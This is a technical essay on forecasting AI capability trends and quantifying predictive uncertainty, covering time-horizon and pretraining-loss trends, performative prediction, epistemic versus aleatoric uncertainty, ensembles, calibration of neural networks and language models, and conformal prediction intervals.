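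Giving more weight to the latest data does not always improve a forecast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. In February the new model Claude Opus 4.6 already scored about 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised the forecast to more than 100 hours. November's 27 hours was much closer to the January median, although the tasks again differ and Cotra had doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the true figure. The February score was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test contained only 19 software tasks that take a person more than eight hours.

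Other researchers have checked how much the trend depends on METR's methods. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions the time scale. For AI models, difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's chart therefore doesn't mean that the difficulty of the tasks models can complete has risen steadily.

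A sensible way to choose between curves is to hide the latest data and see which curve predicts them best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) did this for four measures of capability, and three showed strong evidence of acceleration. This test can only reject curves that fail to predict data already collected, so a curve that passes could still fail next year.

The trend in *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, has changed even more sharply. OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, all measured on the same private code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits the figures with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Extending the earlier line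 from February to November would have predicted a fall of less than 0.02, while the second line gives about 0.12.

The faster decline may not last. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research and unused computing power at once. If so, the decline should slow when the backlog runs out. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a suspicion that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data. Two broad capability indices show no corresponding break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ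 in how well they use additional output.

For an interval to reflect the full uncertainty, a forecaster has to assign some probability to each of these accounts. The forecaster can't get those probabilities from the 13 points on the chart, and the narrow error band around either line is calculated as if one account were certain.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Unlike the weather, people respond to forecasts. A week before the 2016 US election, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach pointed out that voters who read that a candidate is sure to win may decide not to vote. In experiments that Sean Westwood and colleagues published in 2020, forecasts stated as a chance of winning made people more certain of the result and reduced turnout.

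Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave this effect a general mathematical form in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. In their framework, the distribution of the data depends on which model someone has put into use. Suppose a road has a 40-minute delay when nobody publishes a forecast, and each minute of predicted delay persuades enough drivers to go another way to cut the real delay by half a minute:

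actual delay = 40 − 0.5 × predicted delay

A traffic app trained on a million earlier journeys predicts a 40-minute delay, but drivers react to the prediction and the delay is 20 minutes. Its engineers retrain it on the new data, so it predicts 20 minutes, and the delay is 30. The next predictions are 30, 25 and 27.5 minutes, and they settle at about 26.7, where the predicted and actual delays match. The million journeys determined the original prediction almost perfectly but contained no information about how drivers would react to it.

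Retraining works here because the reaction is weak. If each predicted minute of delay removed more than a minute of real delay, the app's predictions would eventually swing between a jam and a clear road. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex.

In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can still come true after people react to it. If the outcome varies continuously with the published number, and both stay within a fixed range, at least one forecast will be correct. In the road example, that forecast is 26.7. But finding it requires knowing how people will react, and the only way to get data on that is to publish different forecasts and see what people do.

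Forecasts that extend current AI trends may prove wrong because people believe them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough. If the steepness of the trends persuaded companies to adopt such limits, the trends would flatten and the forecasts would be wrong.

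## Uncertainty inside models with many parameters

Even when nothing about the world changes, a model's prediction for a new case can be uncertain for two reasons. People with identical records can have different outcomes, and statisticians call this variation *aleatoric* uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. The data may also leave several versions of the model plausible, and they call doubt about which is right *epistemic* uncertainty, from the Greek for knowledge.

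The *law of total variance* separates the two. Let w stand for one version of the model, m(w) for its prediction, and v(w) for the variance of outcomes around that prediction. Under version w, the average of the squared outcome is v(w) + m(w)². Averaging over all plausible versions and subtracting the square of the overall average gives

variance of the outcome = average of v(w) + variance of m(w)

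The average of v(w) is the aleatoric part, and the variance of m(w) is the epistemic part.

Suppose three equally plausible models predict that a patient will recover in 8, 10 and 12 days, and each allows for individual variation with a standard deviation of 3 days. The aleatoric variance is 9 and the epistemic variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or about 2.7. The total variance is 11.7, which gives a standard deviation of 3.4 days. Enough data on similar patients would show which model is right, but that would only reduce the typical error from 3.4 days to 3.

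### Parameters per observation

Epistemic uncertainty depends on how many parameters the data have to determine. In *least squares*, the analyst chooses the p coefficients that minimise the squared errors on n cases. Each fitted value is then a weighted sum of all the observed outcomes. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the variance of a fitted value is σ² times the weight that the case's own outcome gets. These own-weights always add up to p. (With one coefficient, an overall average, each is 1/n. With n coefficients, the model reproduces every outcome and each is 1.) Therefore

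average variance of the fitted values = σ² × p/n

For a million cases, the results are:

| Coefficients | Average variance of fitted values | Average variance of predictions for new cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001σ² | 0.00001σ² |
| 1,000 | 0.001σ² | 0.001σ² |
| 100,000 | 0.10σ² | 0.11σ² |
| 500,000 | 0.50σ² | 1.0σ² |

The last column assumes normally distributed inputs, for which the variance is about σ²p/(n − p). Fitted values are on average as uncertain with a million records and 500,000 coefficients as with 20 records and ten coefficients. Double descent begins once there are more coefficients than records.

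People who collect more data usually build bigger models. Welling (2014), in *Exploiting the Statistics of Learning and Inference*, argued that the capacity of models was growing faster than the useful information in the data. A dataset's predictive information grows more slowly than its size, because later records partly repeat earlier ones. Welling concluded that protection against overfitting was becoming more important in the era of big data.

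### Why the posterior narrows, and when it doesn't

Bayesian statistics expresses epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over the parameters. The analyst starts with a *prior*, which describes what is plausible before seeing the data, and Bayes' rule turns it into a *posterior*:

posterior is proportional to prior × probability of the data given the parameters

(PAC-Bayes theory borrows both names but lets the analyst choose any posterior.)

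For a small fixed model, the *Bernstein–von Mises theorem* describes what happens as data accumulate. Take logarithms, so that the product becomes a sum. The prior contributes one term and the n cases contribute n terms, so the prior matters less and less. Near its peak, the sum of the n terms looks like a downward parabola whose curvature grows in proportion to n. Turning it back from logarithms gives a bell curve centred on the best-fitting value, with

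variance of the posterior ≈ 1/(n × I)

where I, the *Fisher information*, measures how well one case distinguishes between neighbouring parameter values. For a yes/no poll with true share p, I is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the posterior's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), the ordinary standard error. Two pollsters with different priors will end up with nearly the same posterior, unless one of them ruled out the truth from the start.

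The theorem requires a fixed number of parameters, but many models for large datasets add parameters as records arrive. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott gave an example in 1948. Suppose a laboratory takes two readings, a and b, from each patient to estimate the variance σ² of its measurement error. Each patient has a different true level, which the model estimates as (a + b)/2. The average squared distance of the two readings from that midpoint is (a − b)²/4, whose expected value is σ²/2. The maximum-likelihood estimate therefore converges to half the true variance as the number of patients grows, because each new patient adds another unknown level along with the two readings.

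Priors also stay influential in such models. In a 2017 post on Gelman's blog, the statistician Simpson warned that even large amounts of data may never remove the influence of some aspects of the prior in complex models. An analyst who chooses a vague prior is assuming that the data will determine the result, which Simpson called a huge assumption.

Neural networks also violate the condition that different parameters give different predictions. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the output. The neurons in a layer of 100 can be ordered in more than 10^157 ways. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, shows that a network with more neurons than it needs can also divide one neuron's contribution among several in infinitely many ways. Its parameters then stay uncertain even with unlimited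 data. This mostly doesn't harm predictions, because the function the network computes can converge even when its parameters do not.

A wrong model is more dangerous, because its posterior narrows around the wrong answer. Suppose the truth is y = x² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the analyst fits a straight line. The best line is y = x − 1/6. With a million cases, the standard error of its prediction at x = 2 is less than 0.001, but it predicts 1.83 when the true average is 4.

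Fitting a straight line to a curved relationship also inflates the noise estimate, because the estimate includes the line's misfit. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) reports the same effect in classifiers that had to learn a curved boundary. Networks with only one or two hidden neurons were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, even with 20,000 training cases. Adding neurons removed the excess uncertainty. An analyst who saw only that more data made no difference would have wrongly called this uncertainty aleatoric.

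### Models with equal scores that disagree elsewhere

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may still behave very differently on other data.

Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others a day while nearly everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the early counts determine only that difference. If the growth rate is 0.1 a day and D is 2 days, β is 0.6 and about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak. If the growth rate is the same but D is 20 days, β is 0.15 and the peak is 30%. Both versions fit the early counts equally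 well. Counting those early cases more precisely would not distinguish them, but data on how long patients stay infectious would.

For image recognition, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the training images. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, all starting from the same earlier training on 300 million images. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation across copies in percentage points. ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

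| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The scores of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images poorly predicted its score on altered ones. Pairs of copies disagreed on 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Pairs of BiT copies disagreed on 6% and 25%, so the extra training data reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

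The copies failed in different ways, which shows that random choices determined what the training data left open. If the data had simply been misleading, every copy should have failed in much the same way.

The same thing happened in genetics with a linear model. Neighbouring DNA variants are often inherited together, so an analyst can pick any one of a cluster to represent the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores this way to predict pressure inside the eye. All 1,000 did about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. Their accuracy varied far more on participants from other backgrounds, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the British group was only 0.135.

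They also trained 100 versions of the language model BERT to judge how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. But the correlation between a version's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those occupations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so a company that released one of these versions would have left its degree of stereotyping to chance.

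The medical evidence is more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more in performance on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set (p = 0.007). For a model that diagnoses skin conditions, the variation across four skin types was mostly consistent with chance. The p-value for one skin type was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four comparisons. D'Amour and colleagues call the skin-type analysis exploratory.

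### Bayesian networks, dropout and ensembles

Engineers estimate a network's epistemic uncertainty by making predictions with several plausible versions of it and measuring how much they differ.

A *Bayesian neural network* starts with a prior over all its parameters and averages predictions over the posterior, which nobody can calculate exactly for a large network. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* explores the posterior in many small random steps, but the standard version has to go through every record at each step, which Welling considered hopeless for very large datasets. *Variational inference* needs less computation because it replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each parameter, which roughly doubles how many numbers must be stored. These curves ignore how parameters depend on one another and usually cover only the area around one solution, so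 the estimated uncertainty is often too small.

*Dropout sampling* needs only one trained network. Dropout, a common training technique, switches off a random share of the neurons at each step. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on when the network makes predictions, running each case perhaps 50 times, and using the spread of the answers to measure uncertainty. This requires no extra training, but the engineer's choice of dropout rate partly determines the result. Suppose a model with a single input drops that input with probability r and scales it up to compensate when it is kept. The standard deviation of its predictions is √(r/(1 − r)) times the average prediction. With r = 0.1 that is 33% of the average, whether the model learned from a hundred cases or a billion.

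*Deep ensembles*, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced in 2017, are a simple way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty. The engineer trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and averages their probabilities. With five networks, training and prediction both take five times as much computation. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) proves that deep ensembles are equivalent to a Bayesian neural network with a very flexible prior learned from the data. This gives ensembles a stronger theoretical basis, but it doesn't guarantee that the networks' disagreement accurately reflects their uncertainty.

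Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, compared ensembles of Bayesian networks, which combine the two approaches, with ensembles of ordinary networks. Once the ensembles were large enough, the ordinary ones did consistently better on familiar data, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The Bayesian ensembles did better on measures for unfamiliar data.

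Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble doesn't measure the error they share, just as a poll's margin of error doesn't measure its bias. Suppose each network's error is a shared part c plus an independent individual part with mean zero and variance u. Averaging k networks gives an expected squared error of c² + u/k, but their disagreement depends only on u. If c is large and u is small, the networks will agree closely on a wrong answer.

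Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, built a problem where this failure is complete. In medical terms, all the data come from adults, and a hidden fact, equally likely to be true or false, determines how a drug affects children. Adults' outcomes don't depend on that fact, so the best prediction for a child is 50% however many adults the study includes. Young trained groups of eight small networks on a version with some noise, where the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats. The networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 by the end, because all eight had correctly learned to answer 50%.

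Young also shows the opposite failure in linear models with more parameters than cases. In these models, doubling the size of the random starting values quadruples the ensemble's variance for a new case, even though the data are the same. Real ensembles fall between these two extremes.

In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested methods for estimating a neural network's uncertainty, using images, text and advertising clicks. They made the test data less and less like the training data, and every method's predicted probabilities became less reliable under this distribution shift. Methods that did well on ordinary test data often did poorly on shifted data. Ensembles generally performed best under shift, and an ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit. Variational inference worked on small image collections but was hard to get working on ImageNet.

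### Ensembles of language models

Five networks were affordable for the image models of 2019. Few people can afford to train a large language model five times, so Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, mostly compared existing public models that differ in their random seed or training recipe. They split a model's loss into three parts:

- the loss that would remain even with perfect knowledge of how text continues
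- the loss that averaging several models removes, which measures their disagreement
- the excess loss that remains after averaging, which disagreement cannot reveal

In the public model families, ten times as many parameters reduced the disagreement by about 24–37% and the hidden excess by about 42–53%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the excess loss as models get bigger. If that share is 20% at 1 billion parameters, it would be about 30% at 100 billion, using exponents in the middle of the measured ranges. Most of the excess loss would still not show up as disagreement within the ensemble. These shares also depend on an estimate of the lowest possible loss, which nobody can measure directly.

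Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained their own small models, and the disagreement among these hardly changed once the training text exceeded about 25 bytes per parameter. The public models disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text, so an ensemble can give some warning that a subject is unfamiliar.

Building an ensemble takes less computation if you train one model most of the way and then make several copies that finish training separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that the longer the copies share their training, the less their predictions differ. This is a problem for methods that train several small add-ons (known as LoRA) for a single large model. Differences between the add-ons can show uncertainty about the final stage of training, but all of the add-ons inherit the shared model's errors.

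### How much of a life is predictable

In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how children's lives turn out. The organisers provided data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables covering the years from a child's birth to age 9. The 160 teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They could see the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

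The best models explained about 20% of the variance in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% for the other four outcomes. Explaining 20% of the variance reduces the typical error by 11% compared with predicting the average for everyone (1 − √0.8), and explaining 5% reduces it by 2.5%. A simple model with four variables chosen by a social scientist did almost as well. The teams' predictions were also closer to each other than to the actual outcomes.

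The contest can't show that the other 80–95% is aleatoric. If several families had identical records, an analyst could measure how much their outcomes varied, but no two families match on all 12,942 variables. A few thousand families are also too few to learn a complicated pattern from, so 160 teams could all have missed the same one. Ian Lundberg and colleagues later interviewed members of 40 of the families and reported in 2024 that both limits applied. Some important influences were missing from the surveys, and some events happened after the last survey.

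National registers ease the shortage of cases. In 2023 Germans Savcisens and colleagues introduced life2vec, a model that treats a person's life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats text. They trained it on Danish registers of jobs, income, addresses and health, covering a population of about 6 million. It predicted which middle-aged people would die within four years better than the other methods they tried. The correlation between predicted and actual deaths, corrected for people whose fate was unknown, was about 0.41, where 1 would be perfect.

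Such a model can be useful even if its score is modest. Suppose 1.5% of a group die within four years, and a perfect risk model shows that a tenth of them have a 9% risk and the rest about 0.7%. A doctor could act on that 13-fold difference, but the model explains only about 4% of the variance in who dies, because 91% of the people at high risk survive. More records would not change that unless they included something new about each person.

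### Whether the distinction holds up

That last condition leads to the main objection to dividing uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although many textbooks call it irreducible. A coin toss is the standard example of pure chance, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about many practical problems, where a richer model can explain what a simpler one treats as noise. (Radioactive decay may be a real exception, since standard quantum mechanics has no hidden detail left to measure.)

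*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers discuss these two kinds of uncertainty incoherently, using two words for at least four quantities: how uncertain a model is, how far more data would reduce that uncertainty, how accurate the model is, and how much the data vary. The usual formula for epistemic uncertainty measures how much the plausible models disagree now. This only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and the estimate can be very poor.

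One proposal starts from a decision and a measure of how bad each possible error would be, called the loss. Uncertainty is then the loss a person expects from the best available choice, given their current beliefs. If the loss is the squared error, this is the variance. The reducible part of the uncertainty is the amount by which the person expects it to fall after collecting some specified new data.

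Experts who use the same terms can still reach opposite answers about how much epistemic uncertainty there is. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, each certain of a different outcome. Its epistemic uncertainty is as high as possible if the term means disagreement between models, but close to zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible. The labels can also be misleading in practice. *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites three sets of results in which aleatoric measures were better than epistemic ones at spotting inputs unlike the training data, although many engineers expect the opposite.

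Yusuf Sale and colleagues defended the distinction in 2026. According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, they argue that it always depended on a stated setup, which specifies whether the analyst can add records, measure new features or use a richer model. On this view, critics have refuted particular formulas but not the idea. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* largely agrees, but insists on naming the resource that would reduce the uncertainty. It also shows that more data can make a model less certain. In its experiments, a flexible network trained on few cases was overconfident, and additional cases made it less certain and brought its probabilities closer to the truth.

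This reply preserves the distinction but rules out its simplest use, which is to attach one number for epistemic uncertainty to a prediction and collect more data when that number is high. In Young's example, the uncertainty about children is epistemic by the usual formula, yet no number of adults reduces it. In the version without noise, data from a single child would remove it completely. Young therefore separates uncertainty that more of the same data can reduce from uncertainty that only a different kind of data can reduce. Enrolling another million adults would be sensible for a hospital facing the first kind but a waste of money for one facing the second.

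## Calibration and intervals with guaranteed coverage

Once the outcomes are known, we can check whether a forecaster's stated probabilities were right, whatever kind of uncertainty the predictions contain. A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.

### Measuring calibration

One forecast is not enough to check calibration, because the event either happens or doesn't. Analysts group forecasts with similar probabilities into bins and compare each bin's average probability with the share of its events that happened.

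Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to state a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks. These are the results for the 87 that were clearly stated and still open at the time of the forecast:

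| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The model solved nine open conjectures, but its stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54. The *expected calibration error* measures this kind of mismatch. It groups predictions into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between the stated probability and the observed share of successes, weighting each bin by its number of cases. Here it is 51 percentage points.

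This measure also has sampling error. If a perfectly calibrated model makes 100 predictions at 80%, the share that come true has a standard error of 4 points, so chance alone produces an average gap of about 3 points between that share and 80%. The result also depends on where the analyst draws the bins.

A forecaster can be calibrated and still provide no useful information. Someone who gave every conjecture on the list a 10.3% chance would have been perfectly calibrated, since 9 of 87 is 10.3%, but no help in choosing which ones to work on. The model's own probabilities were far too high but did help with that choice. It solved 4 of the 17 conjectures that it rated at 75% or more, and only 5 of the other 70. (With nine successes, some of them on closely linked problems, this is thin evidence.)

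The *Brier score* measures both qualities at once. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to a group of cases in which a share f happen. The average score for the group is

f × (1 − p)² + (1 − f) × p² = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

The first term is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The second is small when f is near 0 or 1, so forecasters score better when they separate likely cases from unlikely ones. If it rains on 30% of days, a calibrated forecaster who says 30% every day scores 0.21, while a calibrated forecaster who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest scores 0.09. ChatGPT scored 0.351 on the conjectures, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.09 for always saying 10.3%.

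### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

If a model's probabilities rank cases well but are too high, rescaling them may be enough to correct them. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed how well this works for image and text classifiers. The paper compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The ResNet was more accurate, but its expected calibration error was 16.5 percentage points, compared with 4.9 for LeNet.

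Training explains part of this. Once a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by pushing its probabilities towards 100%. In one run, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities for those images got worse.

The remedy, *temperature scaling*, uses a single number, the temperature T. A network computes a score z for each category and converts the scores into probabilities by dividing each e^z by the sum of all of them. Temperature scaling first divides every score by T. With three categories and scores of 4, 2 and 0, the top category gets a probability of 87% without scaling and 67% with T = 2. The order of the categories stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy don't change.

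Engineers choose the temperature T on held-out data. For the ResNet, this reduced the calibration error from 16.5 points to 1.3. A more flexible correction with about 10,000 parameters, fitted to 5,000 images, raised the error to 25.5. A temperature that suits one source of data may be wrong for another.

### Split conformal prediction

Temperature scaling usually helps but guarantees nothing. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, does come with a guarantee, and it works with any model. The most widely used version is *split conformal prediction*. Take a model that predicts how many days a patient will need to recover, and a hospital that wants intervals with 90% coverage:

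1. Fit the model on one part of the data, and set aside 999 other patients as a *calibration set*.
2. For each of the 999, compute the error, which is the distance between the predicted and the actual number of days.
3. Sort the errors and call the 900th smallest q.
4. For a new patient, report the model's prediction plus or minus q.

With n calibration cases, the rule is to take the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1) times the target coverage, rounded up.

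The guarantee requires only that the calibration cases and the new case are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. Independent draws from an unchanging source are exchangeable.

The proof uses the rank of the new patient's still unknown error, counting from the smallest, among all 1,000 errors, including the 999 known ones. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes this rank equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the outcome exactly when the new error is no larger than q, which happens exactly when its rank is 900 or lower. The probability of this is 900/1,000, or 90%, and ties can only raise it.

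In general, coverage is at least the target. Rounding can raise it above the target, by at most 1/(n + 1) if there are no ties. With 999 cases and a 90% target, the upper limit is 90.1%, but coverage here is exactly 90% because nothing needs rounding.

Nothing in the proof depends on the model, on a bell curve or on a large sample. With nine calibration patients, q is the largest of the nine errors, and coverage is still 90%. But this 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the distribution of the coverage that a particular calibration set produces. The middle 95% of it looks like this:

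| Calibration cases | Long-run coverage with one calibration set |
|---|---|
| 9 | 66% to 99.7% |
| 99 | 83% to 95% |
| 999 | 88% to 92% |
| 99,999 | 89.8% to 90.2% |

More calibration data makes the coverage more predictable, but it doesn't make the intervals narrow, because their width depends on the model. Even a perfect model can't remove the variation between individual patients. A worse model gives wider intervals with the same coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores are random noise, the resulting sets are valid but useless.

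The basic method gives every patient an interval of the same width. A common improvement divides each error by the model's estimate of how uncertain that case is, such as the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Harder cases then get wider intervals, and the guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor. For a classifier, the error can be 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct category, and the result is a set of plausible categories instead of a range.

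### An average can hide a group

The guarantee holds on average across patients, not for each patient. If 90% of patients belong to a group whose intervals always contain the outcome and 10% to a group whose intervals never do, coverage is still the guaranteed 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) points out that a doctor's predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25 without violating the guarantee.

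If the hospital can name the groups it cares about, it can calibrate the intervals separately for each one. A 90% interval then needs at least nine calibration cases per group, and many more for reliable coverage. Each yes/no trait used to define the groups doubles their number, so a million patients would again be too few after a modest number of traits.

When inputs are so detailed that no two patients share them, a method can guarantee 90% coverage for every possible input, whatever the source of the data, only if its intervals are infinitely long on average. The data can't rule out that patients with a particular set of inputs recover at a completely different speed, so the intervals have to allow for it. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) restates this result and works toward a weaker guarantee.

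Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude solution is to use 99.5% intervals for everyone. Even if all the misses fall in one such subgroup, they amount to 0.5% of all patients and so at most 5% of the subgroup. For bell-curve errors, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals, and covering subgroups as small as 1% makes them 78% wider. Barber and colleagues proved that without further assumptions, essentially no method can do better. The guarantee is this demanding because it covers every conceivable subgroup, including arbitrary collections of unrelated people. Assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes allows much better results in large samples.

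### Restoring coverage under drift

Drift breaks exchangeability because the order of the cases then carries information. If the hospital's errors follow a bell curve whose standard deviation was 3 days during calibration and later doubles to 6, the 90% intervals contain the outcome only 59% of the time.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a simple correction. Let a be the miss rate that the method aims for when it computes the next interval from past errors. It starts at the target, 10%. After each outcome, the method updates it:

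new a = a + γ × (0.1 − miss)

Here miss is 0 if the interval contained the outcome and 1 if it did not, and γ is a step size. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. Each miss then lowers a by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and each success raises a by 0.0005, so it takes nine successes to offset one miss.

This restores the long-run average under any kind of drift. When a falls below 0, the interval includes every possible value and can't miss, so a rises again. When a exceeds 1, the interval is empty and has to miss, so a falls. It can therefore never move more than 0.9 + γ from its starting point. Over T predictions, the updates add up to γ × (0.1T − number of misses). Dividing by γT shows that the share of misses differs from 10% by at most

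(0.9 + γ)/(γT)

With γ = 0.005 that is 181/T, so the guarantee allows a difference of 18 percentage points after 1,000 predictions. Reducing it to 1 point takes 18,100 predictions, or about 72 years of daily stock prices. A useless method could also have this guarantee, for example by giving an infinite interval nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the ordinary one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

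In practice, the adaptive method did much better than its guarantee. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and tracked coverage over two-year windows. They show four stocks for which ordinary conformal intervals clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. On those four, the adaptive method's coverage varied around 90% no more than it would if each day's interval had an independent 10% chance of missing. It also did well on the other eight. But averaging over two years can obscure short runs of misses. Ten misses in a row at the start of a crash would lower the window's coverage by only about 2 points.

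They also predicted the votes for Joe Biden in about 3,000 US counties in 2020, moving from the eastern time zone to Hawaii to imitate election night. Ordinary intervals lost coverage at each change of time zone, while adaptive ones stayed near 90%. The adaptive method's coverage also depended on the error measure, and swung much more widely when the researchers stopped dividing each volatility error by the predicted volatility. The method also needs each outcome before it makes the next prediction, so it wouldn't work for a doctor who waits months for results.

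### How confident language models are

Users of a language model usually get an answer in words, without an interval. The probability that the model assigned to the tokens it produced can serve as a measure of confidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that these probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, with an expected calibration error of 0.7 percentage points, but that later training raised the error to 7.4. The probabilities are harder to interpret in free text, because the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". Many companies don't reveal these probabilities.

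A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of this method with 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones, as people are. This *hard-easy effect* appears whenever confidence tracks accuracy only loosely, because it then falls too little on hard questions and rises too little on easy ones.

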